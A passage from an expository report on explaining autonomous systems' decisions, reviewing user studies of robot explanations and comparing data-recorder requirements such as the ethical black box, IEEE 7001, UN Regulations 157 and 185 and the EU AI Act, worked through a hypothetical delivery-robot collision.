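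At the end, participants saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario, the pancake robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people preferred the full explanation because they had not been thinking about tossing. A robot can avoid this mistake by having the user name the alternative, as the rover's operator did with B.

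The benefit to trust is the best-supported result, because it appeared for both systems. The single difference in understanding could easily be due to chance, since the study tested six scenarios. Winikoff also excluded 27 people because their answers to two sets of trust questions did not match, which may have affected the trust results. The most useful finding for designers is that a long explanation can make a robot that acted correctly look less competent. Winikoff suspects that length or complexity was the cause but did not test this directly.

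Experts may react differently from people recruited online. In *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues tested explanations of underwater vehicles' behaviour on 21 people who worked with such vehicles or their software. The participants watched videos in which an operator asked questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" The system listed possible reasons, such as getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, and gave its confidence in each.

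One system answers questions about an underwater vehicle's actions by comparing the current mission with a decision tree. The tree is based on the account of an expert who watched missions and explained aloud why the vehicles behaved as they did. The system works even when underwater communication is poor and the vehicle sends little data, but its explanations reflect the expert's understanding of the vehicle, not a record of the vehicle's reasoning. If a software update changes the vehicle's rules, the explanations will be wrong until someone updates the tree.

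Three groups of seven people saw either several detailed reasons, only the most likely reason in detail, or several brief reasons. The brief-reasons group rated the improvement in their understanding highest, at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for several detailed reasons and 5.0 for one. Trust was highest with several detailed reasons, but the differences in trust were not significant. Showing several reasons seems sensible, because in one video the most likely reason changed as more data arrived, so an operator shown only one reason would at first have had the wrong one.

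The paper's "mental model" scores are ratings of understanding that measure only whether people felt they had learned something. The researchers also appear to have treated each person's ratings from three videos as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie later showed people online videos of inspection robots that failed to complete their missions. Explanations that included the robot's history increased trust and confidence, but they helped people keep an accurate understanding of the robot only under some conditions. An operator who confidently misunderstands a failure may change the wrong setting.

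### Whether people find more faults

Far fewer studies measure what people can do with an explanation. One early success, the WHY-LINE, records a Java program as it runs and lets developers ask why it did or did not produce a certain output. Koeman and colleagues report that developers found the causes of failures substantially faster with it. But it was unsuitable for runs longer than a few minutes, which would rule it out for most robot missions.

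In a driving study that Winikoff cites, contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding significantly more than ordinary ones did. But people who received contrastive explanations were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. An experiment that measured only understanding would have missed this benefit.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapts the after-action review, which the US Army developed for discussing training exercises, to decisions by AI. A facilitator begins by describing the setting and the AI's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the person assessing the AI states what happened, why, and what they have learned. At the end, the assessor draws conclusions from all the decisions.

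The researchers tested the review procedure by asking people who knew the subject well to look for faults in an AI that played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Everyone could watch the game and see a full explanation of the AI's reasoning, but only one group followed the procedure. That group found more of the faults and made fewer false identifications. On average, its members were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault.

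Since both groups had the same explanations, the procedure must have made the difference. This suggests that operators miss much of the value of a good explanation when they are simply left to study it. The comparison does not show how useful the explanations themselves were, because no group worked without them.

The procedure would be easy to use with the rover. A facilitator would remind the operator that the rover was supposed to visit B. The operator would write down that it went to C, find the reason in the trace and note what they learned before moving on to the next detour. After ten detours, the operator might notice that most of the obstacles were reflections from wet floors, a pattern that would be hard to recognize from a single answer.

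Finding faults in a real robot is likely to be harder than in a game, which has clear rules and a complete replay. The participants also only had to locate faults, not repair them. The rover's operator would still have to decide whether to change the camera software or the threshold for treating a reading as an obstacle, and then check that the change did not cause the rover to hit drums.

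## What data recorders for robots and automated cars must store

Research robots record whatever their designers think will be useful. Four specifications cover what a recorder should store in machines that work among the public. The "ethical black box" is a proposed flight recorder for robots, and IEEE 7001-2021 is a transparency standard from an engineers' association. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane, and the EU's AI Act covers AI systems the EU considers high-risk. A draft UN regulation for fully automated vehicles would require more than Regulation 157.

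| Specification | Status in December 2026 | Machines covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box | Proposal | Robots that interact with people |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Voluntary standard | Any autonomous system |
| UN Regulation 157 | Law in the countries that apply it | Vehicles with automated lane keeping |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Vehicles that drive themselves |
| EU AI Act | Law, but the logging duties start in 2027 and 2028 | High-risk AI systems |

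### The ethical black box

Aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent device for robots, which would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal status. They argued that investigators need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so establish who was responsible. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots without such a device.

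*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the idea of a data recorder to robots with an "ethical governor", a program that checks planned actions against ethical rules. If the recorder stored each step of the governor's reasoning, an investigator could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This works only if the reasoning consists of rules people can read. The internal states of a neural network would fill the recorder without explaining the decision. The paper also recommends a single compulsory recorder standard for driverless cars, as in aviation.

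*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard with three types of record. Each record includes the date, the time and a checksum, which is a short code computed from the record's contents and used to detect accidental damage.

| Record | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the robot (one) | Name, manufacturer, responsible person, recorder version | Robot version, serial number, operator |
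| Index (one) | Number of entries, oldest and newest dates, next free position | Manufacturer's own fields |
| Robot data (many) | Time on the robot's clock | Motor commands and positions, battery, sensors, sound, images, user commands and replies, decision with reason, Wi-Fi, manufacturer's own fields |

Almost everything in the robot data is optional, presumably because robots have different sensors. A recorder that stored only the time could therefore comply. The robot's version number is optional too, although an engineer would need it to rerun a decision on the right software.

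The decision field holds a four-digit code and, if the manufacturer wishes, a reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and stores the reason "obstacle detected". This reason does not include which side the obstacle was on, so an investigator would have to work that out from the eight distance sensors. The example entry for an earlier design, in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), was more informative, with a code for turning left, the angle of 40 degrees and the reason "avoid obstacle right".

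Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues also want robots to use the record to answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?", which they acknowledge would break the one-way rule. A separate program that reads a copy of the record would avoid the problem.

Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) invites comments on the draft and describes it as incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. The standard is open, so any manufacturer could adopt or extend it without paying a fee.

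### What investigators could learn from a staged accident

The researchers behind the black box have also staged accidents to see what investigators would need. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned one in which an actor plays an 85-year-old woman who has collapsed at home. Her care robot has bruised her legs and failed to call for help. The researchers expected that the recorder would have to store video, voice recordings, data from sensors around the home and the robot's estimate of how the user was doing.

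*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later exercise from the same project. In February 2024, volunteers acted out two accidents in a warehouse. In the first, "Paul", who was wearing powered arm supports, argued with his supervisor "Mike", and Mike fell. Later, Paul was lifting boxes alone when the device lost power, and a box fell on his face. The recorder was set up to store 12 values once a second, including the elbow positions, readings from sensors on Paul's muscles, and the decision signals produced from those readings. Because of a real fault that day, it captured no muscle readings.

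Two investigators who had not seen the accidents interviewed the witnesses and then studied the log. The log showed no arm movement by the device during the argument, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but the investigators could not be confident without the muscle readings. For the second accident, every value had dropped to zero, and they correctly concluded that the power had failed.

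But the log would also show zeros if the recorder itself had failed. The investigators therefore suggested a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. They also found the data hard to interpret and wanted graphs and a way to play the events back. They wished they had read the log before the interviews so that they could have asked better questions, but warned that doing so is risky because a log is persuasive and records only part of what happened.

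The investigators recommended that the device not lock up under load when the power fails and that an alarm sound when the muscle sensors stop working. They also recommended keeping coworkers at a safe distance and requiring workers to obey managers' instructions to stop work. The log was clearly useful, but the serious accident was caused by a power cut, not a software decision, so the exercise did not test whether recorded reasons help. The investigators weren't entirely independent either. Carl Macrae, who led them, co-wrote the 2020 plan, under which no project researchers were to join the investigation team.

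### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

Winfield chaired the working group that developed IEEE 7001-2021. The standard sets separate transparency scales for five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The scale for users is the most relevant to operators.

| Level | What users receive |
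|---|---|
| 1 | Documents that explain how the system works and how it will behave in typical situations |
| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest action, on request |
| 4 | Answers to questions such as "What would you do if...?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs |

For investigators, the scale runs from no recording to a log that includes the system's decisions and the reasons for them. A robot can score high for one audience and low for another, for example if it keeps an excellent log for investigators but offers no explanation to a person it has hit.

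The standard leaves the choice of levels to a machine's designers, though a customer can demand particular ones. A city that licenses delivery robots could, for example, require level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators. The standard has no separate scale for maintainers, who would presumably count as users. Level 4 would help them explore how a robot would respond to a new situation, but they would also need to know how it would respond if its settings were changed.

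### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer a car and control its speed for long periods without input from the driver. A car may use such a system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. According to the United Nations, the regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The European Commission planned to add it to the list of UN regulations that are compulsory in the EU.

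Each of these vehicles must have a "data storage system for automated driving". United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines its purpose as showing the interactions between the system and the human driver. The system must store an entry for each of these events:

| Type of event | Entries |
|---|---|
| Change of control | Activation; deactivation; request for the driver to take over; reduction or suppression of the driver's input |
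| Emergency | Start and end of an emergency maneuver; start of a minimum-risk maneuver, such as a controlled stop when the driver does not respond |
| Collision | Detected collision; trigger signal for the vehicle's crash recorder |
| Failure | Severe failure of the system or the vehicle |
| Lane change | Start, end or abandonment of a lane change; start and end of an intentional lane crossing |

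Each entry consists of the event, the date, the time to within a second and, for some events, a reason from a fixed list. The software version that was running must also be identifiable. Most lane-change entries are required only if an emergency, a collision or a similar event follows within 30 seconds.

The recorded reasons are broad categories. For example, the reason for asking the driver to take over may be "unplanned event", which includes roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. An engineer who found 40 such entries could not tell whether to improve the cameras or update the map. An emergency maneuver begins when the car cannot avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 m/s², but its entry has no reason code and does not include what the car detected or how far away it was. In the Tempe crash, such a recorder would have stored none of the software's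 changing classifications of Elaine Herzberg.

A note in the regulation suggests that 2,500 entries correspond to about six months of driving, or roughly 14 a day. A robot that recorded ten decisions a second, like the one in Temel's simulation, would fill 2,500 entries in just over four minutes.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for vehicles that operate without a human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, which will be number 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. The vehicles it covers include cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated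 Driving Systems*, 2026). A parallel text for countries outside this approval system, such as the United States, takes effect only through each country's own rules (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

Under the new regulation, manufacturers must monitor how their vehicles perform on the road, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight (UN News (2026)). The recorder will store much more than the one in Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes time-stamped events plus continuous data around collisions and other triggers, including the vehicle's movements and sensor information. The UN's working group on recorders also agreed to require images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

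Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on what the recorder should store. They note that ordinary crash recorders typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. They sorted the available data into "must haves" and "nice to haves" and tested their list on imagined incidents. They say the data should show what happened and how the automated driving system (ADS) responded. They also want regulators to compare what the system planned with what it did and with the manufacturer's safety claims. This comparison could reveal that a car failed to carry out its plan, but would not necessarily explain why it chose that plan.

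### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after it goes on sale. The Act lists which events to record only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law requires something different.

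The Act also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider's instructions must explain how to collect and interpret the logs. These duties would help an operator investigate a decision, but they do not explicitly require the log to contain the reason for it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

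- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have to meet certain EU safety laws

The later date would apply to most machines that act in the physical world, if the Act covers them at all. An insulin pump controlled by AI is a medical device, so the Act would normally cover it. But the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, so the OpenAPS algorithm might fall outside it. Cars are on a separate list, and the logging duties do not apply to them directly, but the EU must take those duties into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.

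It is less clear whether the 2028 date, or the logging duty itself, applies to delivery robots. They are machinery, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists as a special case after the amendments.

### One collision under all the specifications

In a hypothetical incident, a delivery robot is traveling along a sidewalk at 1.5 m/s when a woman ahead of it stops at a shop window. The robot's software estimates a 0.85 probability that she will stay there and a 0.6 m gap between them if the robot passes. The robot is programmed to pass if the probability is at least 0.80 and the gap is at least 0.5 m. Otherwise it waits, which takes about 6 seconds. The robot starts to pass, but the woman steps back and it knocks her over.

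The table shows what each record would contain if every specification applied to this robot, but the UN regulations do not cover small sidewalk robots.

| Specification | Sensor data | Action | Rationale | Rejected alternative (waiting) | Parameter values (0.80 and 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box, 2022 draft | Optional | Optional | Optional, as a short text | No standard field | No standard field |
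| IEEE 7001-2021 | Depends on the level | Depends on the level | At high levels for investigators | Not a general requirement | Not a general requirement |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | Only listed events, such as a collision | Only categories, for some events | No | No, but the software version is identifiable |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Yes, around the collision | Yes, as events and movements | Not among the main contents in the guidance | Not among the main contents | Not among the main contents |
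| EU AI Act | Not specified | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Under Regulation 157, the entry would record only a detected collision, the time and a way to identify the software, plus an emergency maneuver if the robot had braked hard. This would show that the robot was in control, but not that it had chosen to pass.

The black box would probably give more detail, depending on when it records. The draft suggests storing motor and sensor values every 2 seconds and images every 10 seconds or less often. This robot travels 3 meters between sensor readings and 15 meters between images, so the recorder could easily miss the moment the woman stepped back. With a well-written reason, such as "passing stationary pedestrian", an investigator could still tell that the robot had detected her and expected her to stay where she was.

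The new UN rules would provide the best evidence of what happened, because images from the last 7 seconds would cover about 10 meters of the robot's approach and show the woman stopping and then stepping back. But an engineer would need a fuller decision record to see that the robot had estimated a probability of 0.85, only just above the threshold, and that a threshold of 0.90 would have made it wait.

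### Storage and privacy

Manufacturers' main objection to these requirements is the volume of data. CLEPA, which represents Europe's car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that a duty to keep non-essential data could needlessly increase the cost of cloud storage. Suppliers would bear some of that cost. The usual solution is to keep detailed data only around important events and overwrite the rest. The black box's low image rate also limits storage. The draft's example image is about 307 kilobytes, so one image every 10 seconds would add up to about 1.1 gigabytes in a ten-hour shift.

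Manufacturers and regulators then have to agree on which events should trigger a recording. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a joint submission from vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, argues that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for trucks and buses, and that detected collisions, along with airbag signals or a new trigger, would be better. This is reasonable for investigating crashes, since heavy vehicles often brake hard without hitting anything, but a maintainer wants to study needless braking and near misses too.

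Privacy is a harder problem for a delivery robot than for a lane-keeping car, because the robot's cameras and microphones record passers-by who never agreed to it. Regulators have so far mostly protected drivers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which covers ordinary crash recorders, excludes the vehicle's identity, its location, the driver's details, the date and the time from the recorded data. When someone downloads entries under Regulation 157 together with crash data, national law can require the recorder to replace the date and time with the number of seconds before or after the trigger.

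Relative times preserve the order of events, which is usually enough to reconstruct one collision, but they are much less useful for finding patterns. Without actual times or places, a maintainer could not discover that most of a robot's collisions happened at dusk, or outside the same school. The company could instead keep full records for authorized staff, blur faces, delete sound and give outsiders only a version without times. It would still hold a large collection of street images, so this protects people only if the company restricts access and deletes the images on schedule.

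### Trade secrets, tampering and access

A record of rejected options and thresholds would reveal a lot about how a manufacturer's software works. With enough entries, a competitor could probably estimate how the robot weighs safety against delay. But investigators can see the full record without making it public. The AI Act requires authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence but must protect any trade secrets in it. However, the public then has to trust whoever saw the full version. This was a problem after the Cruise collision in San Francisco, when the company redacted much of the engineering report.

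Manufacturers also have a motive to alter records that show they were at fault. Regulation 157 requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but does not specify a method. The black box draft relies on a checksum, which would reveal a damaged entry but not a careful forgery, because anyone who changes an entry can calculate a new checksum. The draft also calls for a 64-bit checksum, which needs 16 hexadecimal characters, but provides space for only 8.

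A stronger method is to store a cryptographic code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry would then change every later code. The manufacturer could still recalculate all of them, so an outside body would need to receive the latest code regularly. Even this would not protect against a robot that records false data.

A recorder can also lose evidence without any tampering. The draft's example recorder holds 400 entries, so at one entry every 2 seconds it would overwrite its record of the collision in about 13 minutes if the robot stayed switched on. A simple remedy is to lock the entries around a collision until someone has copied them. Regulation 157 addresses some accidental losses by requiring that the data survive a severe crash and remain retrievable without the vehicle's main power. It also requires that the recorder be able to signal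 that it is working, much like the heartbeat the exoskeleton investigators wanted.

The remaining dispute is over who may read the data. Regulation 157 requires a standard connector and instructions from the manufacturer, but national law determines who has the right of access. For the newer recorder, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes an interface based on a public standard. The vehicle's display must also show when automated driving was switched on or off, though data protection rules may limit access to those times.

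The AI Act lets authorities demand logs from a provider, but it gives a person knocked over by a robot no general right to read them. That person would probably depend on the police, a regulator or a court. Giving injured people the raw data immediately would create privacy problems, because the images could show other people. A fairer rule would require the company to preserve the record at once and give it to an independent investigator within a few days.

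### Choosing a new setting from these records

Records designed to assign responsibility also help maintainers when a fault caused the problem. The exoskeleton's log showed a power failure, and an entry for a severe system failure could help a mechanic find a broken sensor. These records are much less useful when the machine worked as designed but had a poor setting.

The software version that Regulation 157 requires can fill part of the gap. If every vehicle with the same version uses the same thresholds, the manufacturer can look them up in its archive. This does not work for a delivery robot whose local operator can change the minimum gap, or for an insulin app that adjusts its own sensitivity factor, because two machines with the same software can use different values.

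More seriously, a collision recorder leaves out ordinary decisions. Suppose a company's robots pass 20,000 standing pedestrians a month and knock over one. A maintainer considers raising the minimum gap from 0.5 to 0.8 m, which would have made the robot wait behind the woman at the shop window. If the expected gap was below 0.8 m in 30 percent of the passes, the change would turn 6,000 of them into waits. At 6 seconds each, they would add 10 hours of delay a month. The maintainer might well accept this delay, but cannot calculate it from the record of one collision.

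The robots could store a random sample of one pass in a hundred, about 200 records a month, instead of every decision. If 60 of those records had an expected gap below 0.8 m, the share among all passes would probably be between 24 and 36 percent, so the extra delay would be about 8 to 12 hours. The sample would contain few near misses, if any, so the robots should also keep a record of every pass in which a person came unexpectedly close.

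Winfield and colleagues expect the black box to help designers and operators debug and improve their robots, as well as investigate accidents. Their draft could support this fairly easily, because manufacturers may define up to 99 fields of their own. One field could contain "gap 0.6 m, minimum 0.5 m" and another "wait rejected, delay 6 s". Together, the two would add less than 100 bytes to an entry. But each manufacturer would choose its own wording, so an investigator or a company with several brands of robot would need different software to read each one. Standard fields for alternatives and parameter values would solve this, and they could be optional, like most of the others.
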